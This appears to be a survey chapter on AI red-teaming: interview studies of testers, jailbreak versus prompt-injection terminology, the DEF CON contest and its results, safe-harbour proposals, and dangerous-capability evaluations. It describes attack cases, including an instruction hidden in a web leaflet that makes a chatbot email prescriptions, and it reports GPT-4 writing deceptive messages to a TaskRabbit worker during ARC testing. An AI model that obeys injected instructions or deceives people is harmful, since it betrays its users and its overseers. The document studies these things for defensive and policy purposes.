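| Several companies' models, DEF CON hacker conference | Harmful replies in general | Visitors to the conference | No specific examples |

What a red team could find depended largely on who was on it. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30–50 minutes on a task and tended to look for harms they could produce quickly, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had more freedom, and some worked on versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Two developers mentioned six or seven months of red-teaming before release. None of the six published the full cost, so an outside group can't easily judge whether it could afford to repeat the work.

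The purposes differed just as much. A team searching for national-security risks has a threat model, meaning it knows which adversary and which harm it is worried about. A team told to find anything "harmful" has almost no threat model. Organisers often leave the instructions open, hoping people will try many different things, but people with little time may all try the easiest thing. Some early testers of Bing Chat called their work red-teaming even though it was not adversarial and they were mostly experimenting to see what the model could do.

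All six exercises exposed harmful behaviour, and in each case more systematic tests seemed to have missed some of it. None led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues see a conflict of interest here, because an internal team has reasons not to recommend stopping a launch, while an outside team may recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it.

They conclude that appeals to red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They are criticizing public claims, and accept that companies may test their models well in private. The six releases are weak evidence for this criticism, since a developer can have good reason to release a model after finding and fixing a flaw. The stronger evidence is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed anything. No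 common standard required developers to report their fixes, and some gave no details.

Flaws that outside researchers reported to developers mostly persisted too. In one exception, researchers showed that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI made this less likely only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

Feffer and colleagues also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks by the kind of harm they studied. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what it is or how serious it is, as they do about hate speech. They call a risk "consentive" if everyone supposedly agrees that a model should never produce such output, as with leaked personal data or phishing emails. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither.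 Feffer and colleagues worry that researchers are concentrating on outputs that may be acceptable in some settings and neglecting outputs that are never acceptable.

This division is less clear than it looks, because security red teams send phishing emails to their clients' staff as part of the job, and a model that drafts one may be helping either a criminal or a security consultant. The proportions still show that most researchers in the survey were studying harms they first had to define.

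As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the team should state which version of the system it will test, which adversary and weakness it is considering, and how much risk is acceptable. During the exercise, it should record who took part, what access and time they had, and whether a real attacker would have the same. Afterwards, it should state who will read the report, what resources the exercise used, and who must fix the problems and show that the fixes work.

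The pharmacy chain from the earlier examples might answer these questions for its chatbot by writing that six testers spent two days posing as customers, that they tried only to obtain fatal doses, and that the chief pharmacist must approve each repair before launch. A reader would then know that nobody had looked for leaks of customers' prescriptions. The list makes a poor exercise easier to recognise, but it can't make the exercise good. It doesn't specify how many testers or days are enough, and Feffer and colleagues present it as a starting point that they have not yet evaluated.

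When NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it asked for more concrete guidance. At least one comment used the term both for testing a model alone and for testing the complete product built around it.

### How red-teamers define their own work

Published reports contain little about a red-teamer's ordinary working day. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems, managed those who did, or studied red-teaming at a university. Most were men in their twenties, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

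Their definitions varied with their employers. One tester at an outsourcing firm, which clients pay to examine their systems, described his job as "simulating adversarial hackers" to find security flaws. A tester inside a technology company said he was not there just to attack or steal information, but wanted to see how the system and its users reacted. Ren and colleagues found the academics more systematic and more concerned with ethics, and gave the example of a researcher who praised constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Since this method is a way to defend a model, his idea of red-teaming included work that a security firm would give to the blue team.

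Only two of the 17 people worked as outsourced testers, so there is little evidence for the contrast. It is still plausible, because a firm that sells attacks on other companies' products has a commercial reason to keep attack and defence separate. Several in-house testers did both. One spent his day planning attacks, carrying them out and then writing recommendations for the departments that would repair the damage.

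At some companies, red-teaming no longer involved an adversary. A tester at a social media platform monitored an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts, and his four-person team divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them, which counted as success. The list came from government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, so the test could reveal only problems the authorities had already thought of.

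Managers also limited what testers could achieve. In 11 of the interviews, red-teaming began after the software was finished, and in four it began just before public release, when acting on a serious finding would be expensive. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another said his team found a way to pause the sensors supplying a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not repair this flaw in the basic design, and managers ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

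These are individual recollections, and nobody checked them against company records. The keyword lists reflect China's rules on online content and may be less common elsewhere. Pressure from a launch date is probably more widespread, since Feffer and colleagues found the same conflict of interest in their mostly American cases.

### From attacking models to building datasets

Academic researchers often red-team with datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had made such datasets or used them in their research. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The interviewers invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted, so the study provides little evidence about company red teams.

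Twenty of the 22 participants regarded red-teaming as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is practically infinite, and the researcher wants an efficient way to find the ones that make a model fail. They usually measured the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply. If 30 out of 100 prompts work but all 30 are rewordings of a single question, the rate is 30% even though the researcher has found only one flaw. Several participants therefore also tried to measure how varied their prompts were and how much of the range of possible questions they covered.

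The other two participants treated red-teaming as the detection of inappropriate content. They first defined the harm, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, then labelled examples of it and tested how well a program could recognise it. Their usual measure was the F1 score, which is high only if the program catches most of the harmful examples and raises few false alarms. Unlike attack success rate, it measures the filter's performance rather than the attacker's.

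Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the two views to participants' training, associating the search view with reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and the detection view with language processing. Their own figures fit this poorly, because at least 12 of the 14 participants who described themselves as experts in language models or language processing must have taken the search view. Most may instead have adopted whatever approach was common in red-teaming papers when they joined the field. Several had started only a few months before the interview, and participants described the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the turning point.

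A shared dataset works like a benchmark. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections. One said he chose his because earlier papers had used it, which let him compare his results with theirs. Star and Griesemer's study of a museum would lead us to expect this, since a standard procedure can spread among people who have never discussed its purpose.

A dataset reflects its makers' idea of harm. One participant decided that prompts about illegal acts mattered more than prompts about fake celebrity news. Another team, working on social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. People who reuse a dataset inherit these choices, and the interviewees rarely questioned them. One exception was a participant who removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with the labels.

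Scoring the replies can be just as awkward. If a model answers a question about bomb-making with invented instructions that could never work, a researcher has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Sometimes a model refuses at the start of a reply and then gives the harmful answer anyway. One researcher was unsure how to label questions about cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. There can also be far too many replies for people to read. A participant who ran competitions had more than two million conversations from one of them, and researchers in that position rely on classifiers or other language models to judge the replies.

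Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single prompts, although participants knew that some models refuse a direct request but comply during a longer conversation. Several said they needed help from other fields. One pointed out that computer scientists can't tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. But none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Six years after Brundage and colleagues proposed a community of professionals from varied backgrounds, these researchers had a community of sorts, with shared datasets and measures, but almost all of its members came from one discipline.

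### Values and labour

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, argue that every red-teaming exercise reflects someone's values, because someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. Developers seldom explain how they make this decision. Their essay compares this with the early years of social media, when companies had their own engineers decide what to remove. The engineers recognised some harms easily and underestimated others, including those that women and minorities faced. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most had a background in cybersecurity or in "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

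Red-teamers have unequal freedom to say what they find. Employees have secure jobs and understand the technology, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from speaking publicly. Outside experts may receive prestige or free use of the model instead of money. Companies have also begun to pass the work to contractors, often overseas, where workers tend to have less protection. These arrangements also influence the results, because a contractor who depends on the next assignment has good reason to stay within the instructions, even if the worst flaw lies outside them.

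Red-teaming can also be distressing. A tester may have to think like a child abuser or a terrorist, invent a plan and read the model's answer closely enough to judge whether it would work. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. They add that red-teamers may suffer "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own conscience, because they write the vile requests themselves. Their essay relies mostly on research into other occupations, and they acknowledge that there was little direct evidence about red-teamers.

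Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies in their study offered no formal psychological support, and that testers looked after one another or kept quiet. One participant said that her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained that it affected their private lives and managers decided that women were less likely to quit. Red teams were often small and junior, which might lead them to let the blue team win. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

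### The dispute between security and machine learning

Some specialists believe AI researchers adopted the term "red-teaming" but neglected much of the practice. Majumdar and colleagues make three main complaints. AI developers usually test something they have already built, whereas a red team should question a project from the start. Developers concentrate on the model and overlook the people and software around it. They also make too little use of what computer security has developed over decades, such as shared catalogues of attack methods and agreed procedures for reporting a flaw to everyone it affects.

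Their alternative follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement, and only part of the work involves writing prompts for the model. For the pharmacy chain, a red team would begin by asking whether a chatbot should answer questions about doses at all. During design, it would examine what happens when the chatbot is unsure and whether a customer can reach a human. Later it would check who can alter the training data, how the system handles heavy traffic, and whether its performance declines as new medicines appear. At the end, it would check that no old chat logs remain in a forgotten backup.

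Most of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed arrived after the software was finished, which supports the complaint about timing. The academic work also shows the narrow focus on models, with 19 of 22 researchers testing one prompt at a time.

The appeal to tradition is weaker, because Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity had already "coopted" red-teaming as a strictly adversarial exercise. Much of what they want to restore is closer to the classes at Fort Leavenworth than to a simulated burglary. Their seven stages would also extend the term to project approval, data management and maintenance, although Feffer and colleagues had complained that it already covered too much. A company could then truthfully claim to have red-teamed a product after doing any one of these activities. The framework also has no worked case, so nobody knows whether it would find more serious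 flaws for the same money.

A more basic objection is that many harms from language models are not intrusions. A user can receive a hateful or false answer without trying to. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a tester who asks for dieting advice while playing a person with a history of eating disorders. Such a person is not attacking the system, which might give a dangerous answer even if it were perfectly secure.

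Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think the security tradition encourages testers to overlook such harms, because it teaches them to imagine a malicious opponent. They cite research in which language models gave harsher criminal judgements and less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Because a single successful prompt would not have revealed this difference, the researchers had to compare the models' answers across the two dialects, which is closer to an experiment than to an attack.

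Repairs also differ between computer security and AI. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that security vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems were not perfectly analogous. They suggested that developers might pay for reports of flaws that nobody could yet fix, because users would at least know about them. A model's behaviour can also vary from one attempt to the next. Some researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had seen an attack work once and then fail, and did not know whether to count it. A security consultant who could not repeat a break-in would have a hard time convincing the client, but a chatbot that occasionally recommends a fatal dose is dangerous even if nobody can make it do so on demand.

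Majumdar and colleagues concede that security methods may not transfer to AI, because its behaviour is probabilistic and its effects depend on the social setting. Gillespie and colleagues accept that the security of a model is still part of the job. The two groups disagree mostly about which failures deserve the most attention, and the answer depends on the product.

The pharmacy chain could need a security team to check whether one customer can read another's prescriptions, language-model testers to check whether the chatbot will disclose a fatal dose, and researchers to compare the advice it gives to people who write in different dialects. A pharmacist who hears only that someone has red-teamed the chatbot cannot know which of these tests they ran.

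## Outside testers: jailbreakers, the DEF CON exercise and safe-harbour proposals

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could try to make a language model misbehave, and many people did. Unlike a developer's own red team, those who posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit had no assignment from a company and no manager to read their findings.

### The jailbreakers

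For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of these testers in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the people who posted most about breaking models and asked each one to suggest others. Many had taught themselves to attack language models, though eight had doctorates. The group's employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm.

Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described a kind of trance in which he spent an hour or two on a question he had not meant to pursue. He also hoped somebody would hire him to do it. Others were worried. One did not trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep more powerful systems under control, and wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could defeat a model's safeguards.

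The testers gained status by posting something new or funny, and they were careful about credit. A man who had collected jailbreaks in a blog post made sure to tell the interviewers that most of them were other people's work. A few prolific posters built collections that even the developers consulted. Members of one professional red team first tried an academic framework, then started over and copied what Twitter users were doing.

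One interviewee estimated that the group's active core was a dozen people on Twitter, who improvised on one another's ideas in group chats. Professional red-teamers from different employers also had an invitation-only Slack channel, which resembled the community that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020.

They took their slang from magic, calling prompts "spells" and models "demons", which gave the study its title. One interviewee defended the joke as a reminder that nobody knew why the prompts worked, which he said kept him from believing his own hype.

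The interviewees had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four red-teaming, four prompt injection and two jailbreaking, and the interviewers heard at least 18 other terms, including "scrying" and "fairness evaluation". Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave it five characteristics: it tests limits, it has no malicious intent, people write the prompts by hand, it depends on teamwork, and it calls for an "alchemist mindset", meaning a willingness to mix things without a theory of what will happen.

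Some of these characteristics follow from the choice of interviewees. People who share their discoveries in public are likely to regard the work as a team effort, and unlikely to tell a researcher that they mean harm. The requirement to work by hand also excludes the automated attacks that DeepMind had published as red-teaming in 2022. Even so, *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, published by NVIDIA, the chip maker where Derczynski works, soon used the five characteristics to define the practice.

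Most of the testers kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. A single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Developers kept updating their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, and a developer who saw an old screenshot might not know which version of the model had failed.

### "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection"

"Jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" refer to different problems. "Jailbreaking" comes from mobile phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke theirs to escape the manufacturer's restrictions, for example to install pirated software. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can take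 control of the database.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) described the same weakness in software built on language models. The software joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, and the model may follow instructions in either part. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety measures. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his rule that an attack is prompt injection only if it combines trusted and untrusted text.

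In the pharmacy example, a customer who talks the chatbot into disclosing a fatal dose has jailbroken it. Suppose instead that the chatbot reads drug leaflets on suppliers' websites, and a criminal hides an instruction in one of them. If the chatbot obeys and emails a customer's prescriptions to the criminal, this is prompt injection. The developer hadn't trained the model to refuse this, since sending emails is an ordinary task.

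Security engineers insist on the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection because it affects who gets hurt and who has to fix the problem. The person who receives jailbroken text has usually asked for it, and the model's developer can respond with better training. A victim of prompt injection may have typed nothing unusual, and the pharmacy chain would have to limit what its chatbot can read and do. One tester whom Inie and colleagues interviewed thought that nobody should build certain applications without a fix. Willison later reported a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, who used a web page to attack a version of Anthropic's Claude that could operate a desktop computer.

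Even specialists confused the terms. Sander Schulhoff, who organised HackAPrompt, a large competition in attacking models, admits in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he had considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection. He found no agreed definitions when writing the competition's paper, so he followed what he took to be common usage. He changed his mind after an argument on X, but his new definitions don't quite match Willison's either. In one passage he writes that a jailbreak involves no developer instructions, which would exclude most attacks on commercial chatbots because they normally run with such instructions.

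Official catalogues have not settled the matter. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* points out that two widely used ones, OWASP's list of risks in language-model software and MITRE's ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar Security accepts that this has some logic, because both attacks use carefully written text, but thinks it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence. Suppose the pharmacy chain reads that a model blocked 98% of "prompt injections". If the testers only typed requests for forbidden content, the chain still doesn't know whether a doctored leaflet could expose its customers' records.

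The word "jailbreak" can mislead even when nobody confuses it with prompt injection. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced, officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had exposed a few minor flaws that were already public, and said other companies' models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

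Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked for an unpaid opinion, did not think it was a bypass. The model had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but had agreed to repair it, which she considered normal defensive work. Her account and Anthropic's may be incomplete, since the company said the government's letter gave no details. Still, the dispute shows that an output may count as a jailbreak because the developer trained the model to refuse it, whether or not it is dangerous or available elsewhere.

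### The exercise at DEF CON

AI Village, which runs the AI programme at the DEF CON hacker conference, began planning a public contest in 2022. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* recounts how the release of ChatGPT nearly ended the plan. A few developers had been interested before the release, but then thousands of people posted harmful outputs without warning OpenAI first, and the developers' lawyers and communications staff saw AI Village as more people doing the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

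Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan with a trial at the SXSW festival in March. Students from a community college attacked an open model and enjoyed it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the idea because it fitted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the office's list of principles. Once the White House was involved, the companies' leaders had to approve the agreement. The negotiations added the conditions that participants would not know whose model they were attacking and that the organisers would disclose flaws only after six months.

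Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models took part: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, with Scale AI supplying the testing platform. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges. Over two and a half days in August, 2,244 people took part, including 220 students SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Michigan Public (2023) spoke to one community college student who had come to the conference just for the contest, in which competitors attacked software with words instead of code.

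Participants chose from 21 challenges, talked to a model, and submitted the conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. They earned points for accepted submissions, and the top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted. The conversation counts below come from *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data. The success rates come from *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, an ITPro Today article about the later transparency report.

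| What the participant had to get the model to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Get the sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Describe a place that doesn't exist | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
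| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently ("overcorrection") | 191 | 40% |

Participants submitted only the conversations they considered successful, so these percentages show how often the graders agreed with them, not how often the models failed. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42.3%, although the slides give 45.39%. The accepted submissions were about 15% of all 17,469 conversations. Even that figure applies only to people who were trying to make a model fail, and some of them may have given up early.

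The contest's wording added to the confusion over terms. One challenge asked participants to copy "a known prompt injection" to get a harmful response, which Willison would probably call a jailbreak. The description of the credit card challenge didn't mention prompt injection, though the challenge was closer to his idea of it, assuming the organisers had put the card number in their instructions to the model.

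The transparency report, which Humane Intelligence published in 2024 with co-authors from AI Village, Google and Cohere, also explains why nobody can use the results to rank companies. The published conversations don't name the developers. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection, so an average across the eight developers combines quite different products. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's main points.

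The participants could attack commercial models without breaking terms of service, and AI Village hoped that some would go on to learn machine-learning security. The companies could present themselves as open to criticism while remaining anonymous in the results. NVIDIA said beforehand that it wanted to work with hackers on good practice for testing. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called the contest the first public assessment of its kind. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers also shared data with Mislove's office and the Congressional AI Caucus.

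### Whether the public changed what counts as a harm

Several of the testers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed thought the press was worrying about the wrong outputs. One considered offensive language a commercial problem, for example in a customer-service bot, but doubted it had much deeper importance. The harms that came up most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and break-ins through systems that accept ordinary language.

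Inie and colleagues used these conversations to draw two distinctions they had not seen in earlier lists of harms. One is whether the user was trying to get the harmful output, and the other is whether it affects the user or somebody else. A user who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into insulting him in private is unlikely to be shocked, but if he tricks a chatbot on social media into insulting a stranger, the stranger has more reason to complain.

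Participants in the DEF CON exercise had less room for such judgements, because the organisers had written the challenges in advance and matched each one to principles in the White House blueprint. Participants could supply a new example of a harm but not a new kind of harm. They chose which challenges to work on, and the two most popular had clear right answers. Only about 1% of conversations concerned overcorrection.

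Grading allowed more disagreement. At a July rehearsal at Howard University, the organiser who wrote AI Village's recap lacked the cultural background to grade some submissions, and concluded that final grades needed more than one person's judgement. Anyone can check a credit card number, but graders may disagree about whether a response contains a stereotype, which is the kind of disputed harm that Feffer and colleagues described.

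The results changed what some of the organisers regarded as the main danger. According to ITPro Today, contestants had the most success when they started from a false premise. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected its economy, and the chatbot wrote about the country's rich reserves of ore, although Qatar is not a significant iron producer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe. The report's summary, as reprinted by OODA Loop, contains a similar warning that innocent users may steer a model towards the answer they want to hear.

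The two accounts disagree about how well familiar jailbreaking tricks worked. The report's summary lists some of them among the most successful strategies, while ITPro Today says the chatbots mostly resisted them. The warning about ordinary users doesn't depend on which account is right, though it is the report's interpretation of the conversations rather than a conclusion the participants drew.

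For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied public red-teaming through 26 interviews and observation at three events. They object that the public can evaluate only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still in development. They see some value in the events as public education, but also want a broader discussion of how much safety people can reasonably expect, starting with harms in everyday life. An event in February 2024 in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, moved in this direction. Its organisers took the idea from DEF CON but put more weight on collaboration, and included practical uses of the models in areas of Black life as well as attacks on them.

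Outside testers can also find failures that a developer's staff would have trouble noticing. In *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares attempts to extract a secret phrase in English and in Khmer. The English attempts took more than an hour and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This is a single comparison, and IMDA only suggests scarce training data as the cause, but a red team without a Khmer speaker would have missed the failure. At DEF CON, the challenge on inconsistencies between languages attracted 414 conversations, fewer than 3% of the total.

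### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Unlike ordinary testers, participants in the DEF CON exercise had permission to try to get around the models' safeguards. Developers' terms of service commonly prohibit such attempts, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. AI Village, an organiser of the exercise, needed accounts that the developers would not ban for repeated requests for inappropriate content. Scale AI, which already handled such accounts for several developers, agreed to manage them.

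*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI developers offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who keep to stated rules. In the legal part of the proposal, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its policy on reporting flaws. In the technical part, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. To tell researchers from criminals, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for applicants, or give people a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

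The developers' best reason for restricting access is also the need to tell researchers from criminals. Both may send the same prompts, and the developer sees only the prompts. Publishing a working jailbreak is risky too, because it helps anyone who reads it. One tester whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had received a single complaint about his posts, from someone who thought he was making jailbreaking fashionable. The DEF CON report accepts that security and intellectual property sometimes justify private testing. But a system in which universities vouch for researchers would do little for a jailbreaker on Discord without a university affiliation.

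*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) addresses what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. Computer security has a settled routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the manufacturer privately, and the manufacturer gets time to fix the flaw before it becomes public, often with a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. For AI, the paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, developers' programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a central way to pass a report to every company whose model might share the problem.

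AI Village had already tried part of this routine at DEF CON in August 2024, when it invited hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so participants had to compare the model with the claims in its documentation. The organisers had deliberately made those claims impossibly ambitious, which presumably made flaws easier to find than cautious documentation would have.

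This definition gives testers and developers a common reference even if they disagree about what is harmful. It also lets a developer narrow what counts as a flaw by promising less. If the pharmacy chain's documentation makes no claim about customers with eating disorders, bad dieting advice to one of them might not count.

The rules changed the kind of work people did. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a winner of the contest explains that the aim was to find major flaws in the model, whereas earlier contests had sought single successful jailbreaks. After the 2023 contest, CSET had asked what AI red-teaming meant. Its *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the answer somewhat clearer, but still saw open questions about how to do red-teaming and what it can achieve.

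Since then, contests have spread faster than agreed ways of acting on their results. In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest against 22 models able to act as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a rate of about 3.4%, and awarded $171,800 in prizes. These figures include failed attempts, which jailbreakers' screenshots usually leave out. But the models were anonymous during the contest, as they had been at DEF CON. OpenAI has also held a contest, and Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* called for more information about what the company did with the findings.

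Private disclosure can work without a contest. In August 2026 Willison described a paper by researchers who had found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They reported it to the three companies, which all acknowledged the report. Afterwards the researchers could no longer make the attack work.

These are partial versions of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. The three companies evidently accept some reports from outsiders, and contest organisers set rules under which people may attack a model. That permission covers only the contest, so someone who tries the same prompts at home a week later is subject to the developer's ordinary terms of service and may lose their account before finding anything to report.

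## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the terms coined around them

Unlike most jailbreakers, frontier-evals groups have an agreement with the developer. They often test a model before its public release, and sometimes test a version without its usual safeguards. They want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, or whether it might one day escape its owners' control. Other testers and several governments have since adopted the terms these groups use for their work.

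### How the groups formed

The first groups grew out of the AI safety community, many of whose members worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The safety community recruits through career advice, prize competitions and web forums such as LessWrong, and many of its members spend a lot of time forecasting AI progress. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, which recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, in 2022.

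ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes these tests as a search for "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its computer, earn money, rent more computing power and run copies of itself. At one point ARC had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. ARC Evals later became an independent non-profit, now called METR.

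The developers had their own teams. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could carry out cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind used a game called Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Apollo Research started in London in 2023 and focused on deception by models. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute the same year and renamed it in 2025.

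These organisations share people as well as interests. Shevlane and his 20 co-authors came from 12 organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. One of them, Shahar Avin, had helped write the 2020 proposal for a community of AI red-teamers. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the British institute, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, later led AI safety work at its American counterpart. A group this small can adopt a new word within weeks, and its members may not notice that outsiders use it differently.

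### Working habits

Frontier-evals groups usually publish first on their own websites or as preprints, and their critics respond in much the same way. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, many critiques of METR's best-known measure appeared on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Publishing this way is fast enough to keep up with new models, as journals often aren't, but no editor has to find a sceptical reader from another field first. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, suggests that by building a separate intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

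Dangerous-capability evaluators also keep more secret than benchmark builders do. Shevlane and colleagues explain that publishing a test set for dangerous abilities lets others train a model on it, and that criminals could also use clever methods of bringing out those abilities. They compare some research that deliberately creates dangerous models to "gain-of-function" work in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it.

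Developers also have trade secrets to protect. METR (2026) wrote its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In exchange, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and learned about incidents inside the company. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carries the same notice.

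The groups share software more freely. The British institute's Inspect is a free, open-source framework for running evaluations. It sends tasks to a model, gives the model tools such as a command line, scores the result and records each step. METR moved its tests to Inspect for the revised version of its measure, and METR (2026) calls the framework widely adopted. Inspect lets two groups run the same task and read each other's records even if they disagree about what the task measures, much as Grinnell's museum collectors used a common notebook format without sharing his theories. Somebody with resources paid for the common procedure at the museum, and a government pays for Inspect.

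### Dangerous capability and propensity

The phrase "dangerous capabilities evaluations" was in use by February 2023, when Leung and two others organised a workshop under that name. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues, published that May, defined it and brought it to a wider audience. In the paper, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and an "alignment evaluation" tests whether it has a propensity to do so.

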